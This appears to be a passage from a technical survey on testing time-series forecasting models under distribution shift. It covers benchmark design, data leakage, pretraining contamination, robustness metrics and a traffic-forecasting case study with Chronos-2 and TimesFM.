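| Synthetic change | Recorded demand | The same series with $b_t$ raised from a chosen day |

Testing on a period later than the training data comes closest to how people use a forecaster. But weather, prices and habits all change together, so the tester can't tell which of them raised the error. Test data from 2024 also covers only the conditions that occurred that year, so if the winter was mild, the test doesn't measure the error in cold winters.

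*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. In one design, models are trained on everything before a fixed date and tested on everything after it. In the other, they are updated as the data arrive and tested on the next few periods. For comparison, *Wild-Time* also scores the same models on held-out examples from the training years.

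With a fixed date and ordinary training, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 79.5% on the photos, from 79.4% to 70.4% on the headlines and from 53.8% to 45.9% on the paper titles. The lower figures are averages over the test periods, and accuracy on the photos was only 63.1% in the worst period. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the average across the six tasks is about 15% for ordinary training.

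None of the 13 training methods was consistently better than ordinary training. Updating the model in time order raised accuracy on paper titles to 50.3%, but its accuracy on satellite images was 44.3%, compared with 54.1% for ordinary training. Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped over time, so their benchmark can be used to compare methods but not to estimate how often such drops occur.

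Holding out a source tests whether a model works for a new person, device or site. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) did this with five of its ten datasets. Sign-recognition accuracy fell from 86.6% to 53.4% on unfamiliar signers, and activity-recognition accuracy fell from 93.4% to 84.4% on an unfamiliar phone or watch. Of eight methods designed for such shifts, the best averaged 67.6% over the five datasets, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training.

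*WOODS* also includes Australian electricity demand, divided into 13 domains by month and holiday. The root mean squared error was 71% higher out of distribution (397) than in distribution (232). Because the training set contains data from all 13 domains, the test measures how well a model handles rare conditions such as holidays, rather than conditions absent from the training data.

### Re-splitting data along a chosen axis

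Someone with a large dataset can create a shift by choosing which part to hold out. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two functions. A characterization function $c$ assigns each example a number or a vector, and a splitting function $f$ uses that value to place the example in the seen or the unseen part. In the table above, $c$ is the day's temperature and $f$ holds out the coldest 15%.

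They applied this to about 45,000 traffic scenes, in which a model predicts where vehicles will move. One benchmark holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. Another clusters the road maps and holds out the most clearly separated clusters. A third holds out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, meaning those that don't affect the car, and deletes these road users from the test scenes. A uniform random split is the control.

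The table gives the change from seen to unseen scenes, averaged over five models. The first column is the error in the predicted final position.

| Held-out scenes | Position error | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unfamiliar maps | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The control makes the other rows informative by showing how little the scores change when the split follows no pattern. The first shifted benchmark is harder to interpret because it combines a shift with a perturbation. Deleting road users probably reduces predicted collisions by itself, since there are fewer to collide with.

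Navarro and colleagues score each model on quality and stability. Quality compares the model's error with that of a naive model that receives only the car's own track, and stability compares it with the model's own error on the random split. The two rankings are nearly opposite. Averaged over the three shifts, Wayformer ranks first for quality, while the naive model ranks last for quality and first for stability. The constant forecast had the same problem, since it could not degrade.

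The exact scores should be treated with some caution because each model was trained only once per benchmark. The naive model misses the final position by about 10.6 metres on the random split, but by about 8 metres on both the seen and unseen parts of the map benchmark. Both benchmarks divide the same scenes, so re-splitting alone can't explain the difference. It may come from chance variation between training runs. The naive model's smaller error on the map benchmark also lowers every other model's quality score there.

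Re-splitting a time series also requires a rule for windows that span both conditions. Bishi and colleagues compare weekday with weekend traffic and count a window as weekend only if every step it forecasts falls on a weekend. Otherwise, a forecast made late on Sunday would mix Monday's traffic into the weekend score.

### A change with a known date

When researchers create the shift themselves, they know what changed and when. One *WOODS* dataset contains short videos of four coloured digits, and the model must predict whether the sum of each digit and the one before it is odd or even. The digits give the correct label 75% of the time in every labelled frame. The colour gives it 90% of the time in the first labelled frame, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

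Models trained on the first two labelled frames scored 10% on the third, so they had relied almost entirely on colour. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues report a gap of 79 points from an in-distribution accuracy of 89.4%. But a model using only the digits can reach at most 75%, so one trained without information about the reversal could close at most about 65 points of that gap.

Which model performs best can depend on the change the tester chooses. If the tester multiplies all demand by 1.2, a model that rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation is almost unaffected once the new values fill the window. The same model may do much worse if the tester instead changes how demand responds to temperature. A synthetic test is therefore evidence of how models handle the change it contains, but provides little evidence of how often such changes occur.

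### How test data leak into training

The crudest mistake is to split overlapping windows at random, as described earlier. If a random 10% of hourly windows form the test set, 99% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A test on new people leaks in the same way if one person's recordings end up in both the training and test sets.

Normalization can also leak information from the test period. Suppose demand is 100 for 300 days and then 140 for 100 days, and training ends on day 300. A model predicts the midpoint between the last reading and the mean. If the mean comes from the training data, it is 100, so the forecast for day 301 is 100 and the error is 40. If the mean comes from the whole series, it is 110, so the forecast is 105 and the error is 35. The improvement comes entirely from values after day 300. Chronos-2 avoids this by standardizing each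 window with the mean and standard deviation of only that window's inputs.

Choosing a model by its score on the shifted data also leaks test information, though less visibly. In another *WOODS* dataset, each signal combines a slow and a fast wave. The slow wave matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training signals but only 10% of the test signals, while the fast wave matches in 75% of both. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained models with 20 random settings per method. One method, invariant risk minimization, is meant to ignore unstable cues such as the slow wave. With this method, the model that did best on held-out training data scored 10.3% on the test domain, compared with 58.8% when they used the test domain to choose the model.

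Nobody could have picked the model behind the second figure without labels from the new conditions, yet anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the method works under this shift. On the five real datasets with held-out sources, a similar use of test data raised the average for ordinary training only from 66.4% to 68.3%, so the amount by which selecting on test data inflates a result depends on how differently the candidate models behave under the shift.

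Choosing test sets is also a form of selection. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Roque and colleagues in which picking four favourable test sets could make 46% of the models look like the best.

### A timeline for a 30-day window

Say a model reads 30 days of demand and forecasts the next 7, so each window spans 37 days. A careless tester assigns each window to a split by its first day, with days 1–600 for training, 601–700 for validation and 701 onwards for testing.

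The last training window runs from day 600 to day 636, so the model trains on the first 36 days of the validation period. The last validation window ends on day 736, and the first test window starts on day 701 and forecasts days 731–737. The tester has therefore already used the outcomes of six of those seven days to choose the model.

Sorting by the days that the model forecasts prevents this, and a gap as long as the input window separates the periods completely.

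| Days | Use |
|---|---|
| 1–600 | Training inputs and outcomes |
| 601–630 | Gap, inputs to the first validation windows |
| 631–700 | Validation outcomes |
| 701–730 | Gap, inputs to the first test windows |
| 731–830 | Test outcomes |

The gap isn't always necessary. On the morning of day 701, a deployed forecaster would have the demand readings for days 671–700, so a test may use them as inputs. The outcomes used in training and validation must still come before the boundary.

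Whether to keep the gap depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the heat pumps all start on day 701, a forecast made at the end of day 710 uses 20 days from before the break and 10 from after it. Scores for days 701–730 measure the model's performance while its window still includes days from before the break, and scores from day 731 measure it once the window no longer does.

### Test sets inside pretraining corpora

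In 2022, *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet et al.) reported that large pretrained models for time series didn't exist. Today's foundation models come already trained, so their training data may already include the period a tester sets aside for testing.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 foundation models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of these, about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Australian Electricity Demand, for example, was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer, split into training and test parts for Moirai, and used as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing all five models on this dataset would be close to meaningless.

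Overlapping datasets can have different names. Elecdemand is a subset of Australian Electricity Demand with its values divided by 1,000, and another electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Searching for identical names would miss both cases, and searching for identical values would also miss the first because the data were rescaled.

In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead try to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. They fine-tune the model briefly on the suspect dataset and divide the relative fall in loss by the distance its parameters move. If the loss falls a lot while the parameters barely move, the model may have been pretrained on the dataset. An easy dataset could produce the same result, so they compare the model with four reference models that had no pretraining on time series.

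They audited six models on 137 datasets, using published lists of training data as a proxy for what each model had trained on. By these lists, TimesFM 2.0 had trained on 8.8% of the datasets, Chronos and TiRex on 13.9%, Kairos and Moirai 2 on 85.4%, and the first Moirai on 96.4%. The 137 datasets include a collection assembled for pretraining, so these percentages aren't contamination rates for a benchmark.

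The best version of the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 60.3%, where guessing gives 50%, and its correlation with the lists was 0.125, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues then ran it on TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets collected after the six models were released, and it classified 97.3% of the model–dataset pairs as clean. They take this as support for the claim that TIME is clean, but the collection date is much better evidence. They had set the detector's threshold to avoid flagging clean datasets. If it also classifies 97.3% of clean datasets correctly in the main test, it catches only about 23% of contaminated ones, and such a detector would classify most benchmarks as clean.

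A series can leak through related series even if no model has trained on it. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without training on it. The mean absolute error was 439 when the model's training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when those data also covered the test period. The same could happen with the 20 held-out towns, because a cold snap would raise demand in the other 80 on the same days.

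Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect with a more varied training set. They trained two versions of a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used both to forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. The index data ended in December 2019 for one version and December 2020 for the other. Up to 1 May, the version with the extra year had an average error of 190, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the year, the two performed equally well. The extra year also added a severe crash to the training data, so some of the gain may come from training on a crash rather than on data from 2020 specifically. Training a third version with a similar crash from another year instead of the 2020 data would separate the two explanations.

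They propose letting developers train on anything, but testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. In the timeline above, if one model's corpus runs to day 790, all the models can be tested only on days 791–830. Those 40 days fit only five separate seven-day forecasts, so a clean comparison may have to wait for more data.

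## Scoring a model under shift

When a model's error rises under shift, comparing that error with a baseline's on the same data helps show whether the model is failing or the data have become harder.

### Harder data or a failing model

Bishi and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on road traffic data alongside a historical average, which forecasts from past averages. One shift goes from most of the speed sensors in Los Angeles to a group of sensors in a separate area, and another from weekday to weekend vehicle counts in San Diego. The table shows the MAE, in miles per hour for Los Angeles and vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego. The historical average's errors before each shift are calculated from other figures in the study.

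| | Los Angeles, main area | Los Angeles, separate area | San Diego, weekdays | San Diego, weekends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.50 | 5.34 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| Historical average | 4.02 | 4.99 | 31.2 | 21.6 |
| Skill of Chronos-2 | −12% | −7% | 35% | −21% |

Under shift, Chronos-2's error rises by 19% in Los Angeles and 29% in San Diego. In Los Angeles, the error of the baseline, a historical average, rises by 24%, so the separate area is harder to predict and Chronos-2 degrades slightly less than the baseline. But Chronos-2 was already less accurate than the baseline before the shift, which the 19% doesn't show. In San Diego, the baseline's error falls by 31% on weekends, so weekends are easier for it to predict. The 29% understates Chronos-2's failure because its error rises on easier data.

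A different approach splits the rise in a single model's error by cause. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on input $x$ under the old relationship between input and outcome, and $R_Q(x)$ its error under the new one. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduce a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that are common both before and after the shift, and write the rise as

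$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{new relationship}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

Suppose a demand forecaster has an average error of 2 on mild days and 6 on cold ones. Cold days go from 20% to 60% of the year, and new heating systems raise the two errors to 3 and 8. The overall average error rises from 2.8 to 6.0. With the weighting that Cai and colleagues prefer, cold days make up 36% of $S$, and the three terms are 0.64, 1.36 and 1.20. The first and third terms come from the change in weather and add up to 1.84, more than half of the 3.2 rise. Training on more cold days might reduce this part. Reducing the middle term, which comes from the new heating systems, requires new data or new inputs.

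The split depends on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler formula that applies the old errors to the new mix of inputs, which attributes 1.6 to the weather and 1.6 to the new relationship. It then searches for the groups whose error rose most. The simpler formula needs an old error for every new input, and an input that never occurred before doesn't have one.

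Neither formula can replace a baseline. If demand becomes noisier, the error of even the best possible forecaster rises, and both formulas attribute the increase to the new relationship. Long input windows also cause difficulty, because Cai and colleagues estimate $S$ with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and if it always succeeds, the two periods have no shared inputs to compare. They allow the comparison to use a few features, such as the day's temperature, instead of the whole input.

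### What an average over regimes hides

Benchmarks usually combine skill over many tasks with a geometric mean of error ratios. Suppose a model halves the baseline's error in three regimes and doubles it in a fourth. Its combined skill is

$$1-(0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times2)^{1/4}=29\%$$

which looks respectable, although the baseline would be the better choice in the fourth regime. fev-bench also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, as *$t_0$* explains, so an error 1,000 times the baseline's counts the same as one 100 times as large. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) adds a win rate, the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models that a model wins, counting ties as half. Against the baseline, the model above wins 75%, whether it loses the fourth regime narrowly or disastrously.

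Skill scores also depend on the reference model. *WhatIf-Bench* measures skill against a forecast that repeats the last value, while *fev-bench* (2025) uses the seasonal naive forecast, so equal scores on the two benchmarks don't mean equal accuracy. *fev-bench* also compares every pair of models directly, but these scores aren't symmetric. If two models have errors of 8 and 10, the better one has a skill of 20% relative to the worse one, which has a skill of −25% relative to the better.

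Worst-regime error is a model's highest error in any regime, rather than an average across regimes. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides traffic into free flow (above 55 mph), congestion (below 25 mph) and transitions (everything else). Using sensors prone to congestion, it compares three foundation models with a historical baseline, which forecasts from past speeds that followed a similar current speed. The table gives the MAE in mph one hour ahead. Its last column gives the coverage of 90% prediction intervals during transitions, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval.

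| | Overall error | Transition error | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** | | | |
| Historical baseline | 12.90 | 9.47 | 81.6% |
| Chronos-T5 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 68.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 6.20 | 9.99 | 68.6% |
| Moirai | 5.84 | 9.72 | 80.3% |
| **San Francisco Bay Area** | | | |
| Historical baseline | 3.11 | 11.05 | 81.7% |
| Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 54.9% |
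| Moirai | 3.09 | 11.33 | 71.6% |

The overall error in the Bay Area is 3 mph, but the error in transitions is about 11 mph. The baseline, a lookup of past speeds, does equally badly in transitions, and the models' skill there is between −5% and 0% in both areas. The high worst-regime error therefore reflects how hard transitions are to predict, and the models' weakness is that they do no better than the baseline.

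Wang and colleagues describe the baseline as far less accurate overall, but this is true only in Los Angeles. In the Bay Area, its error is at most 0.07 mph higher than the models'. The Los Angeles result is also odd because the baseline's overall error is higher than its transition error, so it must have done even worse in free flow or congestion, which should be easier.

The models differ more clearly from the baseline in coverage. Traffic on the edge of a jam will either keep moving at about 65 mph or slow to about 15 mph, but the models' intervals centre on speeds between the two. A slightly wider interval would still miss both outcomes. Wang and colleagues replaced some of each model's sampled forecasts with past speeds, which raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in the Bay Area from 54.9% to 71.2%. The corrected intervals were about 50% to 80% wider.

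Low coverage in transitions doesn't prove the intervals are wrong, however, because Wang and colleagues assign regimes by the speeds that followed the forecast. Suppose traffic stays near 65 mph on 95 mornings out of 100 and collapses on the other five. An interval from 60 to 70 mph covers 95% of mornings, more than it has to, but none of the mornings with a collapse. To test whether intervals are reliable in a regime, the tester has to define the regime by information available when the forecast is made, such as the current speed or the day of the week.

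Coverage also needs to be reported with interval width, since an interval from 0 to 80 mph would cover nearly every outcome. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (2026), Chronos-2 covers slightly too few outcomes but has narrower intervals than its competitors, most of which cover too many. Which is better depends on how much harm results when an outcome falls outside the interval.

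Searching for the worst regime after seeing the results is also unreliable, because small groups have noisy averages and the worst of many will look bad by chance. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, before the search begins, an expert sets the smallest group and the smallest rise in error worth reporting.

### Better than the trend predicts

A new model often does better under shift simply because it does better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to separate the two. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and, for each natural shift, fitted a line to the standard models, predicting accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the usual test set. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line. For errors, where lower is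 better, let $E$ be the reference error, $E'$ the shifted error and $\beta(E)$ the shifted error that the line predicts. Then

$$\rho=\beta(E)-E'$$

Suppose past models follow the line $\beta(E)=1.2E+0.5$, where $E$ is the reference error and $\beta(E)$ is the predicted shifted error. A model with a reference error of 5.0 has a shifted error of 6.5, exactly on the line. Its successor has a reference error of 4.0, so the line predicts a shifted error of 5.3, and the observed value is 5.2. The shifted error has fallen by 1.3, of which 1.2 follows from the better reference error. The remaining 0.1 is the effective robustness, and it could easily be chance if past models scatter around the line by 0.2.

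Degradation is 30% for both models, a third result for the same pair. Along this line, degradation equals $0.2+0.5/E$, which is 30% at an error of 5.0 and 32.5% at 4.0. More accurate models on the line therefore degrade more in relative terms, even though all are as robust as the trend predicts.

A bad model can also have high effective robustness. A third model with a reference error of 7.0 and a shifted error of 8.0 beats the line's prediction of 8.9 by 0.9, yet it is worse than the other two on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is how much an intervention improves performance under shift compared with the same model without it. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples show why both measures are needed. On a test of small changes between video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points, but their relative robustness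 averaged −8.5.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the line fit closely on several image datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models and converted accuracies to standard deviations of a normal distribution before fitting. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on a newly collected version of a popular image test set, and 98.4% on satellite photos from later years. Training for longer, on more data or with other settings moved models along the line.

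This conversion works for accuracies, which lie between 0 and 1, but forecast errors have no upper limit. To use effective robustness in forecasting, one has to fit a line to the errors or their logarithms and check that it predicts the errors of models left out of the fit.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict accuracy on new data. In one dataset of tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. Subtracting predicted accuracy from actual accuracy does not measure robustness in this case, because the prediction can be wrong by 45 points.

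The trend can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which models with higher reference accuracy did worse under shift. This happens when a cue helps on the reference data but misleads on the shifted data, as the colours did in the synthetic videos of *WOODS*. In one case, which used the research paper titles from *Wild-Time*, Teney and colleagues scored models after every pass through the training data. The versions with the best reference accuracy were not the most accurate on later titles, so developers who chose by reference accuracy alone would discard the versions that did best under shift.

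Label errors can also cause shifted accuracy to fall as reference accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images with a misleading regional cue and many deliberately wrong labels. Higher reference accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy among models that memorised the wrong labels, but with higher shifted accuracy among models whose training stopped earlier.

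A good fit can also come from pooling different kinds of examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.86 between reference and shifted accuracy on 71,433 chest X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. They found a similar reversal in a subset containing about half of a dataset of online comments. Some reversal is expected because they searched for examples that would produce it. But it also held for models they hadn't used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive trend, so it isn't just noise from a few models.

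*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks show a clean linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy because their shifts don't reverse any misleading cue. On such a benchmark, a model that relies on shortcuts can look as robust as one that doesn't.

The choice of reference data is also unclear for foundation models. CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, had appeared unusually robust when the reference was the test set of a dataset that the other models had trained on and CLIP hadn't. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that this advantage disappeared with several reference sets, one for each kind of training data. A forecaster pretrained on thousands of other series could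 appear robust for the same reason. If its error on one dataset is relatively high before the shift, the line predicts a high error afterward, and an average result will look robust.

### Nine shifts in road traffic

The two shifts at the start of this section come from a set of nine. Bishi and colleagues applied three kinds of shift to each of three datasets, the two datasets already mentioned and one of vehicle speeds in the Bay Area. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most sensors with a separate cluster. Chronos-2 and TimesFM forecast 12 steps from the previous 512 readings, without training on any of the datasets.

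The aim was to test whether the size of a shift predicts the harm it does. Three measures of size compare the distributions of raw readings before and after each shift. The first is the difference in means. The second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. The third, the Wasserstein distance, is the average gap between quantiles, which the table shows in each dataset's own units. The last two columns give the change in MAE.

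| Dataset | Shift to | Wasserstein distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (METR-LA) | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area (PEMS-BAY) | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego (LargeST-SD) | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
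| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The largest shift in every dataset is the one to off-peak hours, when both models' errors fall. In San Diego, the weekend shift is the smallest, yet it is the only one that reliably increases error. The sensor result there changes sign when the sensors are grouped differently. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between Wasserstein distance and change in error is −0.47, so larger shifts tended to increase error less.

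Much of that negative correlation comes from easy data. When Bishi and colleagues replaced the change in error with the loss of skill relative to the historical average, the correlation rose to +0.02. Los Angeles no longer counted as a failure. San Diego weekends still showed the largest loss of skill, 0.56 for Chronos-2 and 0.40 for TimesFM.

With only nine shifts, a correlation must be beyond about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a value near zero is weak evidence that shift size never matters. The nine shifts also repeat three designs in a single field, and the study tested only two models. Bishi and colleagues cite another study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and foundation-model error across separate datasets. Their own result is best read as a reason not to use these measures to rank shifts within one deployment.

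### Why a change of level does no harm

Both models use instance normalization, which rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation. Let $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of window $x$, and let $g$ be the network that works on the rescaled values. The forecast is

$$f(x)=s(x)\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)+m(x)$$

Now multiply every reading by $a>0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x)+b$ and the standard deviation $a\,s(x)$, so the rescaled window is

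$$\frac{ax+b-a\,m(x)-b}{a\,s(x)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}$$

The network receives exactly the same input as before, and undoing the rescaling gives

$$f(ax+b)=a\,s(x)\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)+a\,m(x)+b=a\,f(x)+b$$

If only the level changes ($a=1$) and the outcome moves by $b$, the forecast also moves by $b$ and the error stays the same. But the Wasserstein distance is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large. Bishi and colleagues tested the property on the released models. Doubling the readings exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts, and adding 1,000 to the readings changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding.

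A change of scale can lower MAE even when the forecasts are no better. If traffic halves and the model's relative error stays the same, its MAE also halves, which would appear in the table as a 50% improvement. On off-peak counts in San Diego, Chronos-2's MAE falls by 34%, but its error relative to the size of the counts rises by 63%.

The proof shows how a large shift can be harmless, but it doesn't explain the harm on San Diego weekends. Bishi and colleagues also measured the distance on rescaled windows, which should have restored the link between distance and harm if normalization alone had broken it. The correlation stayed negative (−0.56 for the Wasserstein distance). All three measures also ignore the order of the readings. If the morning peak moves from eight o'clock to noon, the distribution of readings is unchanged and the distance is zero, but a model that still predicts the peak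 at eight will be badly wrong.

The order of the days probably matters here, because the failure occurs on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error rises by 67% on Saturdays and 2% on Sundays, while TimesFM's rises by 34% on Saturdays and falls by 10% on Sundays. In San Diego, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so a window that ends at noon on Saturday starts early on Monday and contains five weekdays but no earlier Saturday. By Sunday, the window includes Saturday's traffic. Bishi and colleagues tested shorter windows and found that the weekend error changed slightly at 48 hours and rose at 24. An eight-day window would test this explanation directly, because it would include the previous Saturday.

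### When the ranking changes

A shift matters most to someone choosing a model if it changes which one is best. Kendall's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. For $M$ models, count the pairs that keep their order, $n_c$, and the pairs that swap, $n_d$:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{M(M-1)/2}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. For San Diego, Bishi and colleagues ranked two foundation models, two graph neural networks trained on the traffic data (Graph WaveNet and DCRNN), the historical average, and ARIMA, a classical statistical model.

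| Rank | Weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graph WaveNet | Graph WaveNet |
| 2 | Chronos-2 | DCRNN |
| 3 | TimesFM | Historical average |
| 4 | DCRNN | TimesFM |
| 5 | Historical average | Chronos-2 |
| 6 | ARIMA | ARIMA |

Five of the 15 pairs swap order between weekdays and weekends. Chronos-2 falls behind TimesFM, DCRNN and the historical average, and TimesFM falls behind DCRNN and the historical average, which gives $\tau=(10-5)/15=0.33$. Using weekday scores to choose between Chronos-2 and the historical average would therefore give the wrong choice for weekends. In the other eight settings, $\tau$ is at least 0.87, so at most one pair swaps.

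Kendall's $\tau$ depends on which models are included. If a seventh model ranked first on both kinds of day, $\tau$ would rise to 0.52 even though the same five pairs still swapped. $\tau$ also gives a swap between two nearly equal models the same weight as one caused by a large drop in performance. The number of days matters too. Resampling the sensors never changed the ranking, but resampling the days gave values of $\tau$ from 0.20 to 0.47 and a range of −2% to 20% for TimesFM's 8% degradation.

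The same data allow a rough estimate of effective robustness. For the five models fitted to the San Diego data (the four in the table and STAEformer, a Transformer), the weekend error is close to 0.706 times the error on the full test set plus 2.79. All five are within one vehicle of that line. The line predicts weekend errors of 18.1 for Chronos-2 and 18.5 for TimesFM, but their actual errors are 26.1 and 23.8, so their effective robustness is −8.0 and −5.4. The trend is based on only five models, and the full test set includes weekends, but both shortfalls are several times larger than the scatter around the line.

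### Repairs, and a smaller gap with a worse model

Bishi and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the error on San Diego weekends and registered their predictions in advance. One method was a test-time adapter, which updates a few added weights from each incoming window. They predicted that it would cut Chronos-2's degradation by at least 10%. The adapter, whose initial weights were learned from weekdays, lowered the training loss by 13.1% on weekdays held out for validation but raised the weekend MAE from 26.1 to 27.8.

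They also retrained the graph networks on weekdays alone, to see whether a model could handle weekends without training on any. Graph WaveNet's weekend error was then 24.7 and DCRNN's 29.0. The amount of data wasn't the problem, since Graph WaveNet scored 15.4 after training on a random sample of all days and 29.3 after training on an equally large sample of weekdays. This is good evidence that Graph WaveNet needs weekends in its training data, but weaker evidence about Chronos-2, whose pretraining on many other series very likely included weekends.

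Only switching models lowered the weekend error substantially. A router reads the timestamp and uses whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average had the lowest validation error on that kind of day. It chose Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, which gave a weekend error of 21.6. Over the whole test period, the router's error was 20.5, compared with 21.7 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.5 for Graph WaveNet trained on all days. Routing works here because the date shows in advance whether a day is a weekend, and past weekends provide data for choosing the model.

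The last repair added to Graph WaveNet the instance normalization that the foundation models use. Its degradation from weekdays to weekends narrowed from 43% to 26%, but its average weekend error rose from 24.7 to 27.9. The baseline for these figures is the version trained on weekdays alone, because the version trained on all days does better on weekends than overall. The two percentages come from a single training run, but if they hold for these averages, the weekday error rose from about 17 to about 22.

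| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays | Weekday error (implied) | Weekend error | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original normalization | 17.3 | 24.7 | 43% |
| Instance normalization | 22.1 | 27.9 | 26% |

The gap shrank because the weekday error rose by 28% and the weekend error by only 13%. Ranking the two versions by degradation would therefore favor the one with higher error on both weekdays and weekends.

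## Comparing architectures fairly

Normalization alone can decide which of two architectures looks better. On weekend data from San Diego, a Graph WaveNet trained only on weekday data beat Chronos-2. When Bishi and colleagues gave the same network the instance normalization that Chronos-2 uses, it did worse than Chronos-2.

A tester who wants to credit a difference to the architecture has to hold at least eight other things equal.

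| Hold equal | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Information in the input | One model uses a series, such as temperature, that the other never receives |
| Look-back length | One model can copy the same hour last week and the other can't |
| Training history | One model trains on an old regime that the other leaves out |
| Normalization | A change of level harms only the model without it |
| Tuning budget | One model gets 40 trials and the other its default settings |
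| Parameters or compute | One score averages several runs or comes from a much larger network |
| Pretraining data | One model has already trained on related series from the test period |
| Seeds | One lucky or failed run decides the order |

The cleanest way to control for pretraining data is to train both architectures from scratch on the same corpus. Meyer and colleagues trained two small Transformers with the same architecture, one with data from 2020 and one without. A model with a different architecture whose error in early 2020 fell between theirs would beat one and lose to the other, so the outcome would depend on which training data the Transformer had.

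### Linear models against Transformers

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2022) questioned whether attention suits time series. Attention computes a weighted sum over positions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without added position codes, an attention layer that summarises the series 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the same result for 4, 3, 2, 1, although the trends are opposite. A linear forecaster has a separate weight for each position, so it always uses the order. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand et al., 2025) reports that the simple linear models of Zeng et al. collectively beat all the earlier Transformers.

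But the linear models took 336 past steps as input, and most of the Transformers took only 96. On hourly data, 336 steps contain the same hour from each of the last two weeks, while 96 steps cover four days. A linear model could win for that reason alone. Zeng et al. therefore gave the Transformers longer windows. The Transformers' errors mostly did not fall, so look-back length wasn't the whole explanation.

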